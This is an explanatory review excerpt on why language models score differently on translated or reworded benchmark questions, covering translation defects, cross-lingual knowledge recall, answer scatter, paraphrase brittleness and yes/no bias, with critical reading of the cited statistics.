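Lin and colleagues put more weight on a difference between two groups of questions. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions they classed as having many traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those they classed as having few. But they had sorted the questions by the models' answers, not by the Chinese text. All three GPT models had answered the first group correctly in English, but at least one had answered each question wrongly in Chinese. All three had answered the second group correctly in both languages.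 Scores on the first group therefore had room to rise, while the GPT models' scores on the second could only fall, so simply asking the questions again might have produced much the same pattern.

The study also shows that a small mistake can create an effect of this size. In an early version, the rewritten questions had double labels, such as "A. A." before the first option, and rewriting seemed to affect English-centred and Chinese models differently. The difference disappeared once the researchers removed the extra labels. They also found that two of the 228 Chinese questions were paired with entirely different questions in English, so a model that gives different answers to such a pair may well be right both times.

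All of this is consistent with a cue effect, but it means that nobody can yet correct for one by subtracting a standard number of points from scores on translated test sets.

### How much of a gap translation can explain

The share varies greatly with translation quality. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports an audit that found hundreds of translation defects in MILU, a question-answering test in Indian languages. Repairing the test raised three models' scores by only 1.4 to 1.6 points. The same audit found more faults in the natively written part of another test, IndicIFEval, than in its translated part, so avoiding translation doesn't guarantee questions without faults.

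GAIA is at the other extreme. It tests agents, which are models that search the web and use other tools to find an answer. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists revise a machine-translated version in five languages. The gold answer to one question was "CUB", the sporting code for Cuba, but the software had translated it into the Arabic word for a lion cub, so no model could have got the question right. Averaged over the five languages, the revision reduced GPT-5.4's gap to English from 27.8 to 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40.6 to 19.4.

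Those reductions reflect more than corrected errors, because the linguists also adapted some questions to local conditions, for example by replacing American highways with Korean ones. These adaptations may have made the questions easier or harder. Still, Kim and colleagues found that a model's result changed most often on questions that had no longer matched their gold answers (68%) and least often on questions flagged for unnatural language (41%), although a question could have several faults.

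In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) assigned causes to individual failures. Their test gives agents tasks on a simulated phone with emails and a calendar, in English and ten machine-translated languages. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% in the other languages, counting a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. A language model compared failed runs with successful English ones and attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to the translation and 10% to the program that checked the results. Five people reviewed 140 of these verdicts and agreed with 91% of them.

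When the agent failed all three attempts at a task in the other language, the translation was to blame in 59% of cases. When it succeeded at least once, the translation was to blame in only 12%, since the translation can't have made a task impossible if the agent sometimes solved it. A study that examines only complete failures will therefore exaggerate the role of translation, and one that runs each question once, as Plaza and colleagues did, can't distinguish complete failures from occasional ones.

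These results suggest that translation and scoring errors could explain all of a gap of four or five points, especially if the test is machine-translated and the model is strong. These errors are much less likely to explain a gap of 15 or 20 points on short questions that people have translated or checked.

A strong model's score can help limit estimates of how many test problems are impossible. On the original MGSM, GPT-5 solved 95.2% of the Swahili problems, so at most 4.8% of them can have been impossible as translated and scored, unless it had recalled some answers from the English test. GPT OSS 20B solved 75.6% of the same problems, 22 points fewer than in English, so impossible questions can explain less than a quarter of that difference. Other translation errors may also contribute, because strong models can sometimes infer the intended meaning when a weaker model might not. Most models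 did so when one MGSM translation turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday". The corrected test also removed many of these errors, but GPT OSS 20B still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English.

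## Why the same question gets different answers in different languages

Multilingual BERT did much worse outside English even when a passage supplied the answer. On *MLQA*, its F1 was 80.2% in English and 50.2% in Hindi, according to *XTREME* figures reprinted in *Improving Low-resource Reading Comprehension via Cross-lingual Transposition Rethinking* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021). XLM-R scored 83.5% and 70.6%, a gap of 13 points rather than 30. Because the answer was in the passage, these gaps reflect how well the models read Hindi rather than which facts they knew.

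Strong recent models have much smaller gaps on translated tests, and almost none on the corrected version of MGSM. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Global-MMLU scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other current models as a percentage of the same model's English score. These percentages make a gap look small. A model that scores 90% in English and 81% in Yoruba has a relative score of 90%, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba. Anthropic only began including multilingual results in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, in 2026. The first system card to include them, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared English with several languages with little training text.

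School problems and exams mostly cover knowledge that exists in many languages, so a model may have learned the answer separately in each one. Facts written down in only one language are a harder test.

### Facts from a single language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built the *ECLeKTic* test from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, including English, Hindi and Hebrew, and that people had viewed at least 100 times in 2023. For example, Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, has an article only in German. Gemini wrote a question and an answer from the opening sentences of each article. Annotators then removed questions about general knowledge and added details that foreign readers would need, such as that a question about "Survivor" meant the Israeli version of the show. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The language of the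 article is the question's source language, and the other 11 are its target languages.

The models answer without seeing the article. Goldman and colleagues report two scores:

- overall success, the share of cases in which the model is right in both the source and the target language;
- the transfer score, which is the same share counted only among questions the model got right in the source language.

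Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success rate of the eight models tested, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62.3% to 96.0% when the prompt included the article. Flash could clearly interpret the questions in the target languages, so its difficulty was recalling the facts.

When a transfer score is 65%, some of the missing 35% may come from random variation in the model's answers rather than a gap between languages. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in any language. It has no cross-lingual gap, but it will still fail in the target language on about 30% of the questions it got right in the source language. Asking each question twice in the source language would give a proper baseline.

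Accuracy in each language is easier to interpret. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured it for five models in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right in source language | Right in target language | Right in both | Right only in source | Right only in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 19.7% | 8.8% |
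| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 13.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 20.6% | 7.2% |

GPT-5 was right only in the source language in 13.7% of cases and only in the target language in 7.7%, a gap of 6 points. If the model could reach these facts only through the source language, the second figure should be close to zero. Lucky guesses and scoring errors explain some of that 7.7%, as the language model that judged the answers made slightly more mistakes outside English. Some of the facts may also have appeared in other languages, since a missing Wikipedia article is only a rough sign that nobody has written about a subject. Still, the figures suggest that chance plays a considerable part in which version of a question a model gets right.

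### Knowledge that stays in one language

The older explanation of the gap, known as a knowledge barrier, is that a model stores what it learned from, say, Arabic text in a form it doesn't retrieve when asked in English. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They asked models which country a city, artist, festival or other entity belongs to. Several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. The test consists of about 800 questions, each in 13 languages, although the paper describes it as 10,000 facts in 13 languages.

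Each language in the study stands for one country, such as Arabic for Saudi Arabia and Swahili for Kenya. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, made errors on 2.4% of the questions about a country when asked in that country's language and on 9.9% when asked in another. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the rates were 4.6% and 25.8%. Every language contributes to both averages, so differences in difficulty between languages can't alone explain the gap.

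The difference could, however, come from guessing. A model that has no information about an artist may answer "Saudi Arabia" because the question is in Arabic. This guess will be right for every Saudi artist on the list, so the model will appear to have information in Arabic that it lacks in English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that models use shortcuts of this kind, including biases created by the prompt. Counting how often a model wrongly answers "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic would show how much of the difference comes from guessing.

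The barrier seems to depend more on the script than on the language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open-weight reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a set of questions on local topics in 31 languages. In a regression that adjusted for the model, the source language and how well the model reads the language of the question, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the source language. Once they had accounted for script, it made no clear difference whether the question was in the source language or a related one.

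The spelling of names is a likely reason. A Hindi name keeps its spelling in Hindi, but in Hebrew or Japanese it becomes a string of characters that the model may never have seen. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a sentence giving the key name in its original spelling. They used the same sentence without the name as a control. With the name, the accuracy of Qwen3-235B rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on questions in a different script and stayed at 32.7% on questions in the same script, which reduced the gap from 6.6 to 4.1 points.

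Piratla and colleagues found a larger effect. Putting the original names into the translated questions closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. Both experiments may also have fixed faults in the test, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script and a translator may have chosen a misleading one.

An unfamiliar spelling doesn't always block recall. One Hindi question in ECLeKTic asks which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. Models answered it correctly in almost every language, even though the place's name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

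Experiments with hints also suggest that models can still retrieve some of this knowledge. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Giving it the title of the source article raised the score to 75.8%, although a title can reveal the answer, as it would for a question about who dubs Brad Pitt.

Models also fail to recall facts that are available in the language of the question, which a barrier between languages can't explain. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tested models on CLIKE, whose facts appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. The models still recalled more of these facts when prompted to approach a question through other languages.

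### Answers that scatter

Piratla and colleagues propose that models often access knowledge from another language but answer with less confidence, so their answers vary more. In one of their examples, the question "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" comes from an article that exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew.

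Piratla and colleagues asked the question 100 times in each of several languages. They expected guesses from almost any period if the model didn't recognise the name in Hebrew, and guesses clustered around 1992 if it had learned the answer but had low confidence in it. Outside Hindi, the answers varied but centred on the Hindi answer.

To describe the two possibilities formally, they give every possible answer a score. Let z be the list of scores in the source language and α a number that sets how strongly the model favours the answers with high scores. The probability of answer k is then

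P(k) = e^(αz_k) / (e^(αz₁) + e^(αz₂) + …).

A large α makes the model give its top answer almost every time, while a small α spreads its answers out. For the target language, the model has two cases:

- With probability π, the scores are the same as in the source language but α may be smaller. The most probable answer is unchanged, and Piratla and colleagues call the resulting errors unbiased.
- With probability 1 − π, the scores are different and another answer is the most probable. These errors are biased.

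The case is fixed for each question and model, so π is the share of questions whose errors are unbiased.

Repeating a question can show which case applies. Suppose a model chooses between only two years:

| | Source language | Target, unbiased | Target, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1992 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Answers 1986 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Single answer matches the source | | 56% | 44% |
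| Most frequent answer matches the source, after many repeats | | 100% | 0% |

Biased and unbiased errors in the target language look much alike in single answers. After many repeats, the most frequent answer in the source language is 1992. In the target language it is also 1992 if the errors are unbiased, but 1986 if they are biased. Combining repeated answers therefore makes the two languages agree more often if the errors are unbiased and less often if they are biased. Ten repeats are too few when the choice is close. If the model has a 60% chance of answering 1992 each time, the majority answer would still be wrong about 27% of the time, counting each tie as half an error.

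Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of the five models. For ECLeKTic, they converted the answers into embeddings, averaged the ten in each language and measured the distance between the source and target averages. The reference was the distance between answers that the judge had marked as correct, which differ only in language and wording. For about 90% of the questions, the distance between the two averages was no greater than expected from the reference, so they estimate π at about 0.9.

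They also used a version of MMLU in which Chua and colleagues (2024) had translated some of the answer options into random languages. For example, the options for "What is the capital of France?" might be Paris and Berlin in English, Rome in Korean and Madrid in Japanese. The original question is the source and the mixed-language version is the target. Here they compared how often the models chose each of the four options, and estimated π at about 0.95.

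The equation makes another prediction. If the model is very sure of an answer in the source language, it should also be fairly sure in the target language. Let p be the probability of the top answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers and γ the target α divided by the source α. When the errors are unbiased, the probability of the same answer in the target language is at least

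1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − p)/p)^γ).

With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, a probability of 99% in the source language guarantees at least 77% in the target language, but 60% guarantees only 29%. In the experiments, agreement between the languages did rise with confidence in the source language. This result also fits the barrier explanation, because a fact that appears often in the training text is easier to recall and more likely to have appeared in a second language.

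### How much of the gap is scatter?

π is a share of questions, and most questions contribute nothing to the gap, so an estimate of 90% or 95% does not mean that scatter explains nearly the whole gap. GPT-5's gap on ECLeKTic is 6 points, and if 10% of the questions have biased errors, those questions alone could produce all 6 points.

The estimate for MMLU is also generous. When the most frequent option differs between the two versions, Piratla and colleagues count only the difference in how often the model chose the source version's top option. If it chose A 60% of the time in the source and 40% in the target, where it chose B more often, the mismatch is 0.2 instead of 1. The majority answers may therefore differ on many more than 5% of the questions.

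The embeddings raise a different problem. The distance between two averages shrinks as more answers go into them, even if the errors are biased. Let D be the distance between the true centres of the answers in the two languages, and V₁ and V₂ the variances of single answers. The expected squared distance between averages of n answers is

D² + (V₁ + V₂)/n.

The second term falls to a tenth of its initial value as n goes from one to ten, whatever the value of D. A falling curve therefore doesn't show that the errors are unbiased; only the comparison with the reference distance can show that. As with Semantic Coherence, a wrong year may also be counted as equivalent to the right one.

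To avoid relying on embeddings and the judge, Piratla and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions whose answer is a year. After they combined ten answers, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. This is better evidence, but only 18% of ECLeKTic, about 69 questions, has a year as the answer, so the analysis could easily miss a real gap of several points.

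The equation also simplifies how models answer by treating an answer as one random draw from a fixed list. Under this assumption, always taking the most probable answer should remove unbiased errors. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero nearly does this. But at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, while its answers at the default setting averaged 1991.7. Piratla and colleagues suspect that a temperature of zero leads the model into unusual sequences of words, so they combined repeated answers at the default temperature.

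A model's guesses can also centre on the right year by accident. A model that knows only that Kreeda Bharti is a modern Indian sports organisation might guess years between 1975 and 2010, and the average would be close to the correct year, 1992. The average can also differ from the most frequent guess, and only the most frequent guess is a usable answer.

Random scatter is a poor explanation for the differences in older and smaller models. Aggarwal and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, and their answers were short country names. With such short answers, the most probable wording is a better guide to the most probable answer. They still found a difference of 7.5 points for Llama-3-70B and about 32 points for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models either failed to transfer knowledge between languages or guessed according to the language of the question, and both produce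 biased errors.

Piratla and colleagues checked a few of the questions whose answers still differed between languages after averaging and found translation errors. In the Chinese version of one question, a festival called Rock Basement had become "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once it was given the original name. In MMLU, the options "Right" and "Wrong" had sometimes taken on other meanings, such as "bad". Averaging can't remove these errors. The checks covered only a few examples, so they don't show what share of the remaining differences comes from errors in the test.

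### Adding translations to the prompt

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation in answers while generating only one answer per question. They added up to five translations of the question to the prompt, excluding any in the source language's script so that the model never saw the original spelling of the names.

With five translations, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in the target languages rose from 49.0% to 54.5%, and its gap shrank from 10.9 to 3.1 points. GPT-5's gap fell from 6.0 to 3.4 points, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 13.4 to 8.5. An October 2025 version of the paper reported that an instruction in the prompt raised target accuracy by 20% to 25%, but the current version omits this claim.

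These gains fit the scatter explanation but don't rule out a knowledge barrier. Extra translations could help in that case too, because one may contain a more familiar spelling of a name or be in a language in which the model can recall the fact. The gains also relied on translations from the test itself, which people had checked and which ordinary users don't have.

The method didn't help with questions between Hebrew and Indonesian, the two lower-resource languages that the researchers examined separately. Using five translations lowered GPT-5's overall success on these questions from 46.6% to 31.0%. ECLeKTic has only 60 questions from these languages, so part of the drop may be chance, but it is too large for the result to support the method.

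The two explanations are compatible. A model that only partly recognises a transliterated name may choose at random among several candidates, so difficulty recognising names would produce scattered answers. Piratla and colleagues say they don't know why answers vary more in the target language. For the strongest models, the evidence suggests that scatter accounts for a substantial part of the gap on ECLeKTic, and unfamiliar names probably cause some of that scatter. The evidence doesn't support the claim that scatter accounts for 90% of the gap.

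### Searching for questions that fail

Average scores say little about which questions go wrong. In *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) search automatically for questions that models answer correctly in English and wrongly in another language. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4o translates an English question, and a check confirms that the meaning is the same.
2. GPT-4o mini writes an irrelevant sentence connected with one of the wrong answers. The sentence is added to the English question, and its translation to the other version.
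3. Several models answer both versions. A pair scores highly if the models are nearly always right in English and often wrong in the other language.
4. The best pairs receive further sentences, and the process repeats until a pair passes a threshold or the search reaches its limit.

The search produced over 6,000 pairs in 16 languages, and in most languages each pair cost less than five cents. On the Chinese pairs, ten models scored on average nearly 60 points lower than in English, and GPT-4o scored almost 30 points lower.

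The search kept only questions with a large gap between languages, so these figures don't measure the ordinary gap. When the researchers only translated the questions, none met the criteria in the four languages they compared. Adding a sentence without a search succeeded for 3.6% of the Chinese questions, and the full search succeeded for 43.1%. The pairs mainly show that irrelevant text can hurt performance much more in Chinese than in English.

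The results also depend on which models take part in the search. When GPT-4o replaced two of the models answering questions in the search, its loss on the new Chinese pairs rose from nearly 30 to 58 points, while the two replaced models did slightly better than before. The search therefore finds weaknesses of particular models, along with some questions they happened to get wrong that time.

Still, the failures follow a pattern. When Xu and colleagues translated the questions found in Chinese into other languages, GPT-4o mini kept failing many of them in Japanese and Korean but fewer in French, German and Spanish. Failures on questions found in French carried over better to other European languages. Chance errors in the first run would not by themselves produce this pattern. It could come from biased errors that related languages share, or from questions whose answers vary widely in all of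 those languages. Repeating each question would help separate the two explanations.

### When sources disagree

An answer can depend on the language even when the model doesn't have to recall anything. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They then asked the same question in both languages. The facts were more recent than the models' training data, and the researchers used only questions that a model couldn't answer without the articles.

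In one version of the test, the English article lacked the fact. The commercial models used the other article and answered about equally well in both languages. Three small open-weight models scored 12 to 18 points lower when asked in English.

In the other version, a language model had changed the fact in the English article, such as a date or a name. The models now tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question, so a Korean speaker and an English speaker would get different answers from the same two documents. Neither explanation of the gap in recall applies here, because both answers were in the prompt. The models could not determine which article was right, and Ki and colleagues argue that the models should have reported the conflict whichever language the question was in.

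## Rewording the question or its answer options

Rewording a question in its own language rules out translation as the cause of a change in the model's answer. The change could still come from a faulty paraphrase, run-to-run variation or a real dependence on wording. Most of the evidence is in English, where estimates of the average effect on accuracy range from a small gain to a loss of about ten points.

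### Large and small losses in English

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports the ten-point loss, based on tests of two open-weight 7-billion-parameter models on school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, so neither could benefit from its own style. The answer options stayed the same.

| Model answering | Test | Original questions | Reworded questions |
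|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |

Navarro Carranza suspects the models had partly memorised the tests, since rewording would make a memorised question harder to recognise, but did not check the models' training data. Faulty paraphrases are at least as likely a cause. The program accepted any paraphrase that wasn't empty, identical to the original or much shorter than it. It didn't compare their meanings, and Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or omitted information. If 7% of Mistral's paraphrases were unanswerable, that alone could account for Qwen's loss on ARC-Easy.

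Other studies report smaller effects. Paraphrasing had little average effect on most of the models that Romanou and colleagues tested. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reword MMLU questions freely, then gave the reworded questions to nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by −2.9% to +3.8% of its original value. A 2.9% relative loss would lower a model's accuracy from 60% to about 58.3%.

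In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them and judged whether they asked for the same information, and a second model checked that each version followed from the other. Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% were equivalent, depending on the test.

The size of the loss depended on the test. On GSM8K, the school maths test, all 13 models lost between 3 and 6.5 points, averaged over the wordings of each question. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the results ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.9. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, no model lost more than 2.4 points, but most models got under 10% right, so their scores could not fall far.

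Most of the loss on GSM8K came from a minority of wordings. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original questions right and averaged 89.7% over all wordings, but it scored 93.6% when only its most frequent result for each question was counted. This pattern would appear if the model could solve the problems but failed on an occasional phrasing. Occasional faulty paraphrases would also produce it, and with up to 8% of pairs in doubt, they could account for much of a five-point loss.

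Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on TruthfulQA originally and 52.7% by the most frequent result, yet that result differed from the original one on 16.5% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues report that such mismatches reach 23%, but on the factual tests they also counted changes between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, so fewer answers may have changed between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions, but at most 15.9% can have changed between right and wrong, because the model got only 9.1% right originally and 6.8% by the most frequent result.

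### What could explain the disagreement

Model size does not explain the losses well. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and found no clear trend. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 6.3 for the one with 8 billion and 5.4 for the largest (32 billion). However, a similar loss is a larger proportional increase in errors for a stronger model. The largest model's error rate nearly doubled, from 5.8% to 11.1%, while the smallest model's rose from 37.3% to 41.7%.

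Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, argue that strong models are the most dependent on wording. They gave eight open-weight models an average of 20 variants per problem and counted how many problems each model solved in every variant and in at least one. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It solved 38.2% in every variant and 99.2% in at least one. Strong models lost far more from rewording than they gained, whereas weak models often had a net gain.

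Much of this difference arises because a model's starting accuracy limits how far its score can rise or fall. A model that solves 93.4% of the problems can gain at most 6.6 points but lose up to 93.4, while one that solves 9% can gain up to 91 and lose at most 9. The 38.2% figure also depends on the large number of variants, because each one adds another chance of a faulty paraphrase. Some variants went well beyond rewording, such as those that recast a problem as a computer program or a task for a detective.

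The choice of paraphraser seems more important, although the direct evidence is mixed. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the variants, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one variant fell only from 36.2% to 34.5%. Changing the models that checked the variants and marked the answers lowered the share more, from 45.9% to 36.2%. Both paraphrasers were much larger than the 7-billion-parameter models that Navarro Carranza used, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model would write equally good paraphrases. A weak paraphraser with almost no check on meaning is therefore a plausible reason for the unusually large losses on ARC. Confirming this would require running the same two models on carefully checked paraphrases of the same questions.

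### Different kinds of paraphrase

Averages can also differ because studies mix different kinds of rewording. Chataigner and colleagues separated five kinds with AUGMENT. A language model receives rules and examples for one kind of change and writes up to five candidate rewordings. Automatic filters then check whether each candidate follows the rules, keeps the meaning and sounds natural. If none passes, the original sentence stays in the test.

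To check the filters, annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases of short texts about gender from BBQ, a test of social bias. The last column shows how many paraphrases the annotators accepted out of those that passed the filters.

| Kind of change | Example | Accepted by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | "I got your email" → "I have received your email" | 93% |
| Prepositions | "results of the competition" → "results for the competition" | 89% |
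| African American English | "They are walking too fast" → "They walking too fast" | 83% |
| Synonyms | "Google bought YouTube" → "Google acquired YouTube" | 67% |
| Active to passive voice, or the reverse | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 43% |

Some models became more accurate with some kinds of change and less accurate with others. On BBQ, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B rose by 1.9% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, so its average over all five kinds hardly changed. Differences were larger within MMLU, where Gemma 3 12B lost nearly 12% of its accuracy on abstract algebra when the grammatical voice changed, but gained 5.6% on econometrics with synonyms.

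The changes on BBQ are better evidence than the extremes on MMLU. MMLU has only 100 abstract algebra questions, so a relative loss of 12% is at most 12 questions. With nine models, five kinds of change and eight subjects, a few differences of that size may well arise by chance. The filters also worked worst on voice and synonym changes, and two annotators judging the same synonyms agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. The algebra result may reflect questions damaged by the rewording as much as difficulty with the passive.

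The type of paraphrase can explain part of the disagreement between studies. Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms in both the questions and the answer options, and models' scores fell by an average of 7.7 points. Chataigner and colleagues reworded only the questions, and one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, scored 6% higher on MMLU with synonyms. When a study mixes several kinds of rewording, its average depends on the mixture.

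### Paraphrases in six languages

Campese and Lauriola extended the comparison to English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They took 500 questions from SimpleQA and 500 from PopQA-TP, a collection of short questions about people, films and other entities. Three large language models, Mistral Large 3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3.5, each wrote three variants of every question in every language, for a total of 54 variants per question. The variants were full questions, chatty messages or search queries, such as "Annie Jump Cannon stars classified per hour 1913".

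Eleven models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters answered in a few words, and Mistral Large 3 graded the answers. The main results use only the three variants per language that Mistral wrote. These results include Semantic Coherence, the average similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers, here multiplied by 100. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Coherence, overall | Lowest language | Highest language |
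|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 3.8B | 26.0% | 41.7 | Vietnamese, 42.0 | Chinese, 49.2 |
| Phi4 14B | 27.3% | 47.3 | Chinese, 51.6 | English, 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6% | 43.1 | Italian, 46.7 | Vietnamese, 56.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.4% | 44.0 | Chinese, 45.2 | Vietnamese, 50.9 |
| Qwen3 80B | 35.1% | 49.1 | Italian, 54.5 | Vietnamese, 59.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.3% | 46.1 | German, 51.1 | Vietnamese, 55.1 |
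| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 28.9% | 38.6 | Vietnamese, 38.6 | English, 44.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 31.5% | 51.6 | German, 57.1 | Vietnamese, 59.6 |

For most models, the overall score is lower than the score in any single language, presumably because it also compares answers between languages.

Among the Qwen3 models, coherence rose from 4B to 80B and then fell at 235B, although the largest model was more accurate. Apertus 70B had the highest coherence of all eleven models but an accuracy of only 31.5%. Campese and Lauriola report that coherence correlated with accuracy at 0.39 over all languages and 0.64 in English, and with model size at 0.42 and 0.49 respectively.

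These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only eleven models. The margin of error around 0.39 runs from about −0.27 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Correlations calculated from the published table are also weaker than those the paper reports, at about 0.26 over all languages and 0.55 in English.

The accuracy figures are themselves doubtful, because two tables conflict. The first gives Qwen3 4B an accuracy of 31.6% on the three Mistral variants. The second gives it an average of 7.8% across all nine variants (the column headings are evidently shifted by one, because the last column is the average of the other six). Even if the model had failed the six other variants, 31.6% on the Mistral ones would make its average 10.5%. So the tables can't be based on the same questions scored in the same way. The lower figure is easier to believe, since Faghih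 and colleagues measured the same model at 1.7% on SimpleQA. Until someone resolves the conflict, the correlation with accuracy deserves little weight.

Qwen3 235B scores lower than Qwen3 80B in both tables, at 46.1 against 49.1 with three variants and 44.5 against 47.0 with nine. The largest model may not be less consistent, however. Campese and Lauriola suggest that it varies its wording more, which lowers an embedding-based score even when the answers state the same fact.

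Comparing coherence between languages is harder still. Campese and Lauriola conjecture that Qwen3 scores well in Vietnamese because the language has no tense or number endings, which limits how much the wording can vary. If that is right, the score partly measures a property of Vietnamese. But DeepSeek-R1 had its lowest coherence in Vietnamese, so high scores in that language aren't a general rule. The embedding model may also place unrelated short answers closer together in one language than in another. Researchers could check this by measuring how similar the answers to unrelated questions are in each language and using that as a baseline.

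### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions don't need embeddings, but a model may favour "yes" or "no". Takayama and colleagues reworded such questions in four ways: with synonyms, antonyms, phrases inviting agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models answered "yes" more often when the question included a phrase inviting agreement, and they were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Some of these tendencies were present before developers trained the models to follow instructions, and that training didn't fully remove them.

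*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tested in English, German and Polish leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. People usually lean towards agreeing. A model with a general preference for "no" can still say "yes" more often when a phrase such as "isn't it?" invites agreement.

A preference for "yes" or "no" helps explain why models contradict themselves when a question is reworded with an antonym. Suppose a model doesn't know whether Canberra or Sydney is larger and answers "no" 80% of the time. It will contradict itself by giving the same answer to "Is Canberra smaller than Sydney?" and "Is Canberra larger than Sydney?" 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if it had no preference. With synonyms, the two answers should match, so the same preference makes the model look more consistent.

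Adding a phrase that seeks agreement can make a model less likely to agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on statements ending in short tags. Under one set of instructions, 35 models agreed significantly less often with a statement ending in "right?" than with the neutral question. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised average agreement by 27.3 points, and agreement rose in 103 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the tag was "right?" and 14 points more often when it was "maybe?".

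Part of that difference comes from a change in what the user asks. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" makes a weaker claim than "I should go with Luna, right?", so a model can reasonably accept the first and reject the second. Whether to go with Luna also has no gold answer, so the result shows how strongly a single word affects agreement but not how often it makes a model wrong.

### Rewording the answer options

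In multiple choice, the wording of the options can matter as much as that of the question, especially under likelihood scoring. Janeiro and colleagues found a 5.3-point gap on ARC-Easy between their English and Spanish models, which were trained on the same content. The gap nearly disappeared when the models wrote their answers instead of being scored by likelihood, but the prompts also differed. The likelihood-scored test put the English words "Question" and "Answer" around the Spanish text and gave no worked examples, while the written-answer test gave five examples in the model's own language. Janeiro and colleagues also changed these conditions step by step while keeping likelihood scoring.

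| Set-up | English model | Spanish model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English labels, no examples | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Labels in the model's language, no examples | 71.6% | 67.6% | 4.0 |
| Labels in the model's language, five examples | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.8 |
| The same, with paraphrased options | 70.4% | 70.7% | −0.3 |

About two thirds of the original gap disappeared before anyone reworded an option, so the wording of the options can explain at most the remaining 1.8 points, or 2.3 points when averaged over three training runs.

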